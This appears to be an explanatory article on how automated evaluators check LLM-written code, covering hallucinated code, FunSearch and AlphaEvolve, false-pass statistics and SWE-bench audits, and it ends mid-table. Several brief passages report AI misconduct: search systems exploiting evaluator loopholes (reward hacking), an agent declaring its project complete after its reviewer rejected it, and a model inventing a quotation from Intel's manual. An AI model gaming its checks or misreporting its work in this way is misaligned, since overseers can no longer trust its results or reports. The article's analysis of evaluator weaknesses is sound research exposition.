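# Automated evaluators for code written by language models: what running and scoring a program can and cannot guarantee

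## What is an automated evaluator, and what is it meant to protect against?

An automated evaluator is a program that runs another program and either scores it or rejects it. Programmers have used such tools for decades to check one another's work. They have become more important since large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text on request, began to write code in quantity. A language model can produce code that looks right to an experienced reader but does not work, and running the code is often the easiest way to find out.

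In everyday software work, the evaluator is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code with known inputs and pass it if the results match the answers the programmer expects. Standard benchmarks for coding models, such as HumanEval and SWE-bench, also use tests to mark answers. In mathematics and optimisation, the evaluator is usually a scoring function, which runs a program and returns a number for how good its output is, such as how many kilometres a delivery route covers. Many evaluators combine the two by rejecting any program that fails a test and scoring the rest. Both kinds of evaluator can accept a wrong program, known as a false pass. For example, a function that should return the absolute value of a number but returns the number unchanged passes every test in which the number is positive.

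### Hallucinated code

In language models, hallucination usually means fluent output that has no basis in fact. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to code that looks correct but relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements".

The clearest case is an invented package. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as npm, which serves the JavaScript language. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly downloadable models 270 requests, nearly all of them impossible to satisfy as worded. One request was for code that uses the npm package dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, answered with an install command, a worked example, a set of options and a security tip. The same request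 misled 16 of the 17 models. Such answers are a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install the attacker's package.

A model may also misuse a function that does exist. Gao and colleagues give the example `requests.get("url", data={"k": "v"})`, which calls the `get` function from requests, a Python library that fetches web pages. Search terms for a web address should be passed as `params`. Passing them as `data` puts them in the request body, which servers commonly ignore.

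Other code crashes when it runs. *CodeHalu* (2024), a study that judges hallucination by running the code, describes programs that try to access a list position or dictionary entry that does not exist. For example, a Python program that tries to read the tenth item of a nine-item list stops with an error message.

Code that runs to the end but computes the wrong thing is harder to notice. For example, Dasu and colleagues modify a textbook exercise, finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, by requiring the stretch to have an even length. If a model reproduces the textbook solution, the program runs normally but solves the original problem instead.

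The code may even be sound while its description is false. Another request in the same study is for the "Zeta-Gradient BFS algorithm", which does not exist. Breadth-first search (BFS) is a standard way of exploring a network, and a model can return an ordinary BFS under the invented name. Answers in which only a comment, name or explanation was false made up 43% of all hallucinated answers in the study. That share is high largely because the study included impossible requests. Among the 70 hallucinated answers to comparable requests that had a solution, it was 11%.

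Researchers disagree about where hallucination ends and ordinary error begins. Dasu and colleagues reserve the word for code that refers to something non-existent or makes a claim that cannot be true. Under their test, a fault is an ordinary error if a perfect debugger could repair it without changing what the program refers to. A wrong loop limit is therefore a bug, while a call to a package that nobody published is a hallucination. *CodeHalu* and *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, also count code that runs but misses its requirements. This broader sense is more useful for evaluators, since a failed test looks the same whichever fault caused it. In this sense, hallucinated code looks plausible but calls things that do not exist, does not run, or does not do what its description says.

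### The search loop

Evolutionary program search runs a language model and an evaluator in a loop. The model rewrites programs that have scored well, and the evaluator's scores determine which new versions the system keeps. A candidate program is one that the model has proposed but the system has not yet accepted. The best-documented early system is FunSearch, from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes each of its steps. The paper applies FunSearch to bin packing, for example, where items of different sizes arrive one after another and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as it can.

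In FunSearch, the user begins with a specification, a function `evaluate` that scores solutions. In bin packing, a solution that uses fewer bins scores better. The user also supplies a starting program, which can be trivial. For bin packing it was best fit, a common rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Most of the program is a fixed skeleton that takes the items in turn, calls a short function to give every bin a priority, and puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. The language model may rewrite only that short function, which is called the editable region. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a fixed skeleton usually improves results, because a model that also has to recreate the known parts has more chances to break the whole program.

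To build a prompt, the system takes two earlier programs from its database, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds only the first line of a version 2. The language model writes the rest, which requires little knowledge of the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

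The evaluator then runs the new candidate on a set of inputs, such as several sequences of items. FunSearch discards any candidate that exceeds its time or memory limits or produces invalid output. The output contract is the set of conditions that every output must meet before it can be scored; a packing with an overfull bin, for example, would break it. The system then combines each remaining candidate's scores on the separate inputs into one, for example by taking the mean.

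Surviving programs go into the database, which keeps several separate populations, or "islands", so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands. To build the next prompt, the system picks an island at random, groups its programs into clusters with identical scores on every input, and chooses a cluster with a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the island fills and then resets. At a temperature of 1, a cluster that scores three points above another is about twenty times as likely to be chosen, and this preference grows stronger as T falls. Within a cluster, the system favours shorter programs.

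Then the loop starts again. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. A typical set-up used 15 machines to sample from the model and 150 evaluators to score the programs. The cycle involves no human judgement. A candidate's score and, to a lesser degree, its length determine whether later programs are built from it.

How much such a score guarantees depends partly on what the program produces. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no closed loop of three or four links. An evaluator can check the finished network for every such loop. An output like this, whose correctness a program can check completely, is called a certificate. A bin-packing rule does not provide a certificate, because its score covers only the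 sequences on which it ran and its users care about future ones. For rules like this, developers use held-out tests, which they keep out of the search and use only to judge its result.

### From FunSearch to a commercial product

Researchers were evolving programs long before language models existed. Genetic programming, the older field, relied on mutation rules that people wrote by hand for each kind of problem, and good rules were hard to design. A language model trained on human code can suggest sensible changes without them. Lehman and colleagues used one to evolve programs for simulated robots, scoring each program by how far its robot travelled. FunSearch, which appeared in December 2023, later applied the method to open research problems. Its results included a larger "cap set" (a set of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known.

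Google DeepMind announced the system's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems, and four of the differences directly concern the evaluator.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can be hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
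| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Metrics | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples because it uses stronger models and puts far more into the prompt, including earlier programs with their scores, background literature and instructions from the user. Checking each candidate can therefore take more computing, up to the order of 100 hours. To avoid using that much on weak programs, the user can arrange the test cases in stages of rising difficulty, so that a candidate advances only if it does well enough in the earlier stages. The user can also add a score from a second language model for qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Because that score is a model's judgment, it is weaker evidence than a measurement from running the program.

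Within a week of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Sharma (2025) presented *OpenEvolve*, an open-source system with the same four parts: a component that builds prompts, a group of language models, a pool of evaluators and a database of programs. Sharma repeated AlphaEvolve's experiment of packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 to maximise the sum of their radii, and reached 2.634 against AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve under a free licence in September 2025. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that it found a better packing than AlphaEvolve's after only 150 samples, partly because it filters out candidates that closely resemble earlier ones before running them. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

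AlphaEvolve is now a product of Google Cloud, Google's computing service for businesses. A private preview began in December 2025, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced its general release on 9 July 2026. A customer supplies a starting program, with the editable region marked, and an evaluator that "compiles, tests, and scores" the candidates. The evaluator runs on machines the customer chooses and sends only results back to Google. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, one run can produce up to 100,000 programs, and the default model has been Gemini 4 Argon since late October 2026. The service always maximises the score, so a customer who wants a faster program has to submit its running time as a negative number. The reference recommends scores that vary continuously, because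 a pass or fail alone gives the search too little guidance. The evaluator can also return test results as text, which the model uses in its next attempts.

The early customers used the service mostly for practical optimisation. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in the routes its staff take through a warehouse. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates. These figures come from customer statements that Google selected. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy".

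### The goal and the evaluator

Automated evaluators were designed from the start to protect against hallucinated code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the evaluator "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". Novikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that evaluation allows AlphaEvolve "to avoid any incorrect suggestions" from the underlying model, but it can avoid only the kinds of errors that the user's evaluator tests for.

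The intended goal is what the people running a search want, whether or not they have written it into the evaluator. A specification gap is any difference between that goal and what the evaluator rewards. Suppose a parcel company pays its couriers for each parcel they scan as delivered before noon. The gap is that the company wants customers to have their parcels by noon, but it pays for scans. A courier who parks at five to twelve and scans everything still in the van earns full pay. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a specification gap instead of doing the task. A gap can also do harm when nobody exploits it, since an honest courier who brings every parcel on time but leaves it in the rain also earns full pay.

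In program search the gap arises easily because users express their goal in more than one place. An AlphaEvolve user writes a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The problem statement goes into the prompt and influences what the model proposes, but it is not used in scoring, so a requirement that appears only there does not affect how the system selects among the results. Users also often do not know all their requirements in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated at the start.

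The retailer Coolblue, one of Google's early customers, wanted demand forecasts that would keep enough stock in its warehouses over both the coming week and the coming month. To capture that goal, its evaluator combined accuracy over 7 days and over 28 days and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low. A plain measure of accuracy would have treated a shortage and a surplus of the same size as equally bad. Evaluators can have loopholes even in mathematics, where goals have unusually exact definitions. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report that it sometimes exploited such loopholes instead of finding genuine solutions.

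## Why does running the code filter out hallucinations?

Running a program tests it against things the language model did not write, such as the Python interpreter, the packages on the machine and the checks in the evaluator. A call to an invented function fails even if the function looks plausible.

Judging code without running it is much less reliable. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a program would pass its tests, measuring how often each ranked a correct program above an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. On HumanEval answers from a DeepSeek-Coder model, asking the model to check its own work scored 57%, and Pylint, a common tool that looks for faults in Python code without running it, scored 55%. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal activity to estimate how closely the code follows the request, scored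 86%. However, it scored only 69% on BigCodeBench, which is closer to practical programming, and it had to learn from programs that tests had already marked.

### From parsing to the score

Python first parses a candidate program, which means working out its structure from the text, and rejects it if, for example, a bracket is missing. This stage removes few programs because language models rarely make syntax errors. *CodeHalu* checked 105,958 code samples and found no syntax errors from seven of the 16 models. Only 2% of the hallucinated answers that Dasu and colleagues collected would have failed to parse.

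Invented names are a much bigger group. Python stops with an error when a program imports a package that is not on the machine or calls a function that does not exist. Dasu and colleagues placed 47% of the hallucinated answers they studied in this group. Among the 70 hallucinated answers to requests that had a real solution, the share was 73%. But Python looks up a function's name only when it reaches the line with the call, so tests can miss an invented function if none of their inputs make the program run that line.

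*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the most recent figures for invented packages. Churilov repeated an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the packages named in 199,840 answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Commercial models have hardly improved since then, but DeepSeek V3.2, the one openly downloadable model in the new study, now does about as well as they do.

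An evaluator catches all of these only if it runs candidates with a fixed set of packages. If it installs whatever packages a program imports, an invented name may match a real package, in which case the import succeeds and a stranger's code runs inside the evaluator. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own machine were already on PyPI, the Python registry, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

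A program that has found everything it needs can still crash, run out of memory or never stop. No general method can tell in advance whether a program will finish, so evaluators set a time limit, which also rejects correct programs that are too slow. These failures are easy to detect and, for good models, fairly rare. *CodeHalu* collected tasks that each tended to produce a particular kind of failure. GPT-4, the best performer in that 2024 study, exceeded a memory, time or numerical limit on 2% of the samples prone to such faults, but failed on 58% of those prone to logical errors.

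Logical errors get through all the earlier stages, so the evaluator has to examine the output. In the `requests.get` example, the misplaced search terms cause no error message, and the only sign of the mistake is that the wrong web page comes back. If a task asks for a stretch of numbers with an even length, an evaluator that checks the length will reject the textbook solution whenever it returns a stretch of odd length. Voronkova and colleagues attribute about 78% of incorrect programs to logical errors. This share is much higher than the figures from Dasu and colleagues would suggest because Voronkova and colleagues count every program that fails its tests, including those with ordinary bugs.

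The evaluator then scores the programs with valid output. A packing rule that wastes half of every bin is valid, but it ranks near the bottom even if its comments describe the results as near-perfect. The search is then unlikely to build on it.

This arrangement also makes language models' tendency to guess fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues trace part of the hallucination problem to the way developers evaluate models, which often rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. A confident wrong guess can waste a programmer's afternoon, but in FunSearch it uses up only one run of the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating and scoring two million programs costs $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

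### The cap set evaluator

The filter is at its strongest on the cap set problem. Each point is a list of *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Coordinates are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add to 0 in every coordinate. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given *n*.

FunSearch's evaluator returns the number of points if the set is a cap set and `None` if it is not. In two dimensions, the set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) scores 4, because the four possible choices of three points sum to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and none of these is (0,0). Adding (2,2) creates two forbidden lines. The points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which wraps around to (0,0), and so do (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2). A program that returns all five points therefore scores `None`, with no partial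 credit for the original four.

The language model writes a function that gives every point a priority. The fixed skeleton then builds the set by going through the points from highest to lowest priority and adding each one that does not complete a line. Even a function based on a nonsensical idea therefore produces a valid cap set as long as it runs, though usually a small one.

In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and around 3^1,600 possible sets, far too many to try one by one. The largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. An ordinary laptop can check the new set in about a second. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so a program can take each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, work out the third point and confirm that it is not in the set.

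The result is secure because the 512 points are a certificate. A mathematician can check them with a correct program, which is short enough to write afresh, and doesn't have to trust the language model, the search or Google DeepMind. A formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, is a certificate in the same sense. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, which affects the cost of finding such a set but not the validity of the set they found.

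The certificate proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but it does not rule out a larger one. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

### Bin packing

In the bin-packing evaluator, the skeleton passes the evolved rule only the bins with room for the next item. The evaluator then checks the whole packing and returns the negative of the number of bins used, so fewer bins score higher. Each packing proves that the items fit into that many bins, and anyone can check it.

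The claim people care about, that one rule is better than another, has no such certificate. Suppose every bin holds 10 units and the items arrive in the order 5, 3, 5, 7. Best fit puts the 3 in the bin with the first 5, which leaves a gap of 2 that no later item can fill, and it uses three bins in total. A rule that avoids small gaps starts a second bin for the 3, then fills the first bin with 5 + 5 and the second with 3 + 7. This rule scores −2, and best fit scores −3. But if the items are 5, 3, 2, best fit needs one bin and the other rule needs two. The evaluator scores both rules correctly on both sequences, but which rule scores higher depends on the sequence.

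The rules that FunSearch evolved resemble the careful rule, as they use the fullest bin only when the item fits tightly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved them on generated sequences, then tested them on a standard benchmark with the same number of items. The evolved rule needed 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit. It did even better on longer sequences, but these results don't establish how well such rules work on other kinds of items. The evidence is good but statistical, so a new collection of sequences could overturn it, unlike the result for the 512 points.

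### How much is due to evolution?

Both results came from an evolutionary search, so on their own they do not show how much the evaluator contributed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the system without evolution on a related problem, the search for a full-size "admissible set", a structure from which mathematicians build large cap sets. The complete system succeeded in two of five runs. When the language model wrote every program from the same starting prompt, it failed in all five. Random changes to the code that followed hand-designed rules, with no language model, did even worse and were still at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003 after more than 50 million programs.

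Those comparisons count programs, and Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this flatters evolution. A token is a word or part of a word, and tokens determine most of what it costs to use a language model. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and grows as the search goes on. In their runs an evolved program cost between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a program written from the task description alone cost 4,000 to 6,000. (FunSearch's prompts held just two short functions, so its own comparison was probably less lopsided.)

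Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. For each task, they also had the same model write 8,000 independent programs, and they scored the evolved and independent programs with the same evaluator. They excluded programs that had exploited the evaluator and compared the two groups at equal numbers of tokens, which gave independent sampling roughly six times as many attempts. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best independent score, with the range across the three systems. The last column repeats the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three.

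| Task | Equal programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

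With GPT-5 mini, evolution gained 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. All three exceptions were on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program keeps improving it. The gains were much larger with Gemini, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task.

The comparison also favours independent sampling, because it stops when the pool of independent programs runs out. That happens about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs, when the evolved scores were still rising, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. Token counts also leave out the computing time needed to run the evaluator, which has to score about six times as many programs under independent sampling. This hardly matters when a check takes a second, but it could decide which method is more efficient for AlphaEvolve, where one candidate can need 100 hours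 of computing.

Evolution therefore accounts for anywhere from none to a great deal of the success. The evaluator is harder to do without, because someone with 8,000 independent programs still needs a reliable way to find the best one.

### Correct results and important ones

An evaluator can confirm that a result is correct without showing whether it matters. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) raises this doubt about the system's most publicised result, a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculates that if the matrices contain only ordinary numbers, the method needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications. Applied repeatedly to large *n*×*n* matrices, it takes time proportional to about *n*^2.79, while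 the best known algorithm in theory takes about *n*^2.37, though that algorithm is wholly impractical.

Davis is also unsure how exciting AlphaEvolve's result on the "kissing problem" is. The problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the system raised the record from 592 to 593, and the proven upper limit is 868. Davis, a computer scientist who disclaims expertise in mathematics, leaves specialists to judge the result. The AlphaEvolve team had tried over 50 problems but, when Davis wrote in June 2025, had published the statements of only the 13 on which the system beat the record. Even if all 13 results are correct, this selection can make the system look more capable than it is.

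FunSearch raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the new bound is still far below the upper bound of 2.756. Most of the improvement came after the researchers read an evolved program that had scored well and noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets and found much larger ones.

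### Comments, explanations and reports

Running a program does not check its comments. In FunSearch's prompts, for example, the description above each function the model has to complete calls it an "improved version of" the previous one. This is false for most of the roughly one million programs in a search, but it does no harm because the evaluator ignores it. A false comment in a high-scoring program is a bigger problem, because the score can make the comment look reliable to a person reading the code.

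In 21% of the hallucinated answers that Dasu and colleagues collected, the code would run, only the claims about it were false, and the model expressed no doubt. One request was for code that relies on a processor writing 64 bytes to memory in a single indivisible step, which the relevant processors do not guarantee. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual guaranteeing this behavior and built a data structure that relied on it. Code like this may pass many test runs, because the fault appears only when two processor cores use the same memory at an unlucky moment.

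Reports on a whole project are even further removed from what the evaluator runs. The trade publication R&D World describes a research experiment in which an AI agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

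## How much does a passing score prove?

A pass is proof when the evaluator checks a certificate, such as the 512-point cap set. Most programs come without a certificate, and some wrong programs pass their tests, so for these programs a pass is only evidence of correctness. As with a positive medical test, the chance that a passing program is correct depends on how common correct programs were among the candidates.

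Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is correct, that correct ones always pass, and that a share *f* of the wrong ones passes too. The chance that a passing program is correct is the share of candidates that are correct and pass, divided by the share that pass at all:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an evaluator scores 100,000 candidate programs and passes 2% of the wrong ones, so *f* = 0.02. If 5% of the candidates are correct, 5,000 correct programs pass along with 1,900 wrong ones, and a passing program is correct about 72% of the time. If only one candidate in a thousand is correct, the same evaluator passes 100 correct programs and 1,998 wrong ones, and the figure drops to about 5%. For 95% of passing programs to be correct in the second case, the evaluator could pass only about one in 19,000 wrong programs.

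Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so a pass is weaker evidence of correctness there, and those are the problems people most want help with. The exception is an evaluator that never passes an incorrect program (*f* = 0), such as the one for cap sets. Its passes are all reliable, however small *p* is.

Very small values of *p* occur in practice. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied SPR and Prophet, two systems from before the era of language models that repair a bug by trying many small changes to the code and running the program's tests after each. On 45 of 69 real bugs, neither system could produce a correct repair, so any repair that passed was wrong. On the rest, there were typically hundreds to a thousand times as many passing repairs as correct ones. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as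 any other program in the study, the ratio was only in the tens. Allowing more kinds of changes made correct repairs possible for more bugs, but the systems often found fewer correct repairs, partly because they first came across wrong ones that passed.

SPR and Prophet still did fairly well because they tried the most likely changes first. Prophet's first passing repair was correct for 15 of the 19 bugs that its standard version could repair. In the formula, a good ranking raises *p* before the tests run.

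### Sampling until something passes

A common way to use an evaluator is to keep asking a language model for programs until one passes. The table shows the result for *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that something passes | Chance of getting a correct program | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 51% | 37% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 72% | 72% |

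Trying more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass, but does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula. If a candidate is correct with probability *p*, and an incorrect candidate passes with probability *f*, then the chance that a single candidate passes is *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance of ending up with a correct program after *N* attempts is (*p*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor is the chance that a passing program is correct, which does not depend on *N*.

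In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that a cheap, weak model can't always match an expensive, strong one by making more attempts, as many had hoped. More attempts make it likelier that some program passes the tests, but they don't make a passing program likelier to be correct. If the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes.

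One study collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and 50 per task on MBPP, a similar set. It used the original tests as the evaluator, then used much larger sets of tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to find which of the passing programs were wrong. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small model, wrote a program that returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

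Weaker models had a larger share of their passing programs fail the extra tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. Several models had a maximum accuracy below that of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, which made up nearly half of the HumanEval tasks. The extra tests also had faults. On 28 MBPP tasks, they rejected every program that had passed the original tests, so Stroebl and colleagues excluded those tasks.

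In practice, a passing program is less likely to be correct the more attempts it took, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model based on figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them on 87% of attempts, while the rest are hard and it solves them on 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. On the first attempt, about 16% of passing programs are wrong. Only tasks without a passing program are tried again, so most easy tasks drop out. By the third attempt, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and 58% of passing programs are wrong.

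If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the third attempt loses more than it gains, even if computing is free. In the actual data, if a bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts is at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues examined. If the harm is great enough, the best number is zero. The researchers do not estimate the ratio of harm to benefit for any real use, and for some models the decline was much more gradual.

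Iyengar's later test used data from 17 models on HumanEval, including the data that Stroebl and colleagues had released. It confirmed the ceiling and also found that the *wrong* programs of stronger models pass more often. The share that passes, *f* in the formula, ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because they measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which also depends on *p*. If the weaker model were correct on 10% of attempts and the stronger on 90%, then 88% of the weaker model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the stronger model's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the same tests miss a larger share of them, so a developer who measured an evaluator's error rate with an older model needs to measure it again with a newer one.

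Iyengar also shows that the ceiling matters little when attempts are few. In the table's example, a perfect evaluator would raise the chance of getting a correct program from 37% to 40% after ten attempts, and from 72% to 99% after a hundred. The loss can never exceed *N* times *f*, so it is small for a handful of attempts with decent tests. A search like FunSearch's, with a million samples, is at the other extreme.

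Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight models. A majority vote of nine verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict on these problems, though it did help on a set of science questions.

### The best of many noisy scores

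An evaluator that measures something, such as running time, can mislead even if every candidate is correct. Suppose 1,000 programs all take exactly 100 milliseconds, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, and a search keeps the program with the fastest measurement. If the errors are normally distributed, the fastest of the 1,000 measurements is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the true time. The selected program therefore appears to take about 93.5 milliseconds, an improvement of more than 6% that is due entirely to measurement error.

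The figure of 3.2 comes from a standard formula, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out. The expected largest of *N* errors, in standard deviations, is

*m*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. Any of the *N* errors can be the largest, and the other *N* − 1 must then be below it. The result is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The overstatement keeps growing as the search tries more candidates, but slowly.

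The top score among many candidates tends to overstate how good the winner is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The overstatement shrinks when the candidates really differ, because part of the winner's high score then reflects real quality. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the overstatement by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If that share is half, the best of 1,000 candidates looks about 2.3 standard deviations better than it is. Noise can also hide a real improvement. A program that is two standard deviations better than 1,000 equal rivals gets the top score only about one time in eight.

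Noise in a score can come from the choice of test inputs as well as from timing. With bin-packing rules, it comes from the choice of sequences, so running the evaluator again on the same sequences can't reveal it. Testing on new sequences can reveal it, because the winner's luck on the old ones doesn't carry over. For the same reason, timing the winning program again gives an unbiased estimate of its speed, unlike the measurement that selected it.

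### How weak are real test suites?

Developers rarely know *f* for their own tests. The "false-positive rate" that auditors usually publish is the share of passing programs that turn out to be wrong, which depends on the model as well as the tests.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on a system for programming contests, gives early figures for how often passing programs are wrong. For each of several collections of problems, the researchers randomly picked 50 problems on which one of their models had passed the tests, and read one passing program for each. They found that 60% of these programs were wrong on APPS, which averages 21 tests per problem, compared with 30% on HumanEval, which has about eight. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to their quality, though the model had also made far more attempts per problem on APPS, which tends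 to raise the share of passing programs that are wrong.

In CodeContests, the researchers' own collection, 62% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The researchers made more tests by altering existing inputs, such as by changing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output for it. After they had about 200 tests per problem and had removed the problems that still had too few, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%, or two in 50. Many of the remaining programs were correct but too slow for the contest's time limits. If those also count as failures, the share rises to 46%.

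EvalPlus, the 2023 project behind HumanEval+, gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. It took the expected outputs from a reference solution for each exercise. This approach is easy for a short function with plain inputs and outputs, but much harder for a change to a large program.

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of that harder kind, takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from that time, and submits a set of code changes called a patch. The patch passes if it succeeds on hidden tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and does not break a selection of older tests. The developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own fix, so they had no reason to anticipate every way another patch could be wrong. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept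 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this screening measured only whether tests reject correct patches. Other researchers have since looked for wrong patches that pass.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these audits. One, PatchDiff, examined 877 passing patches from three systems. The researchers first ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, not just the ones the benchmark selects. They then generated new tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix.

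*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) audited all 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the existing tests never reached. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. *SWE-ABS* also ran the same patches through the tests from an earlier project, UTBoost.

| Audit | Passing patches | Evidence against a patch | Share of patches |
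|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 | fails the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff | 877 | behaves differently from the developers' fix | 29.6% |
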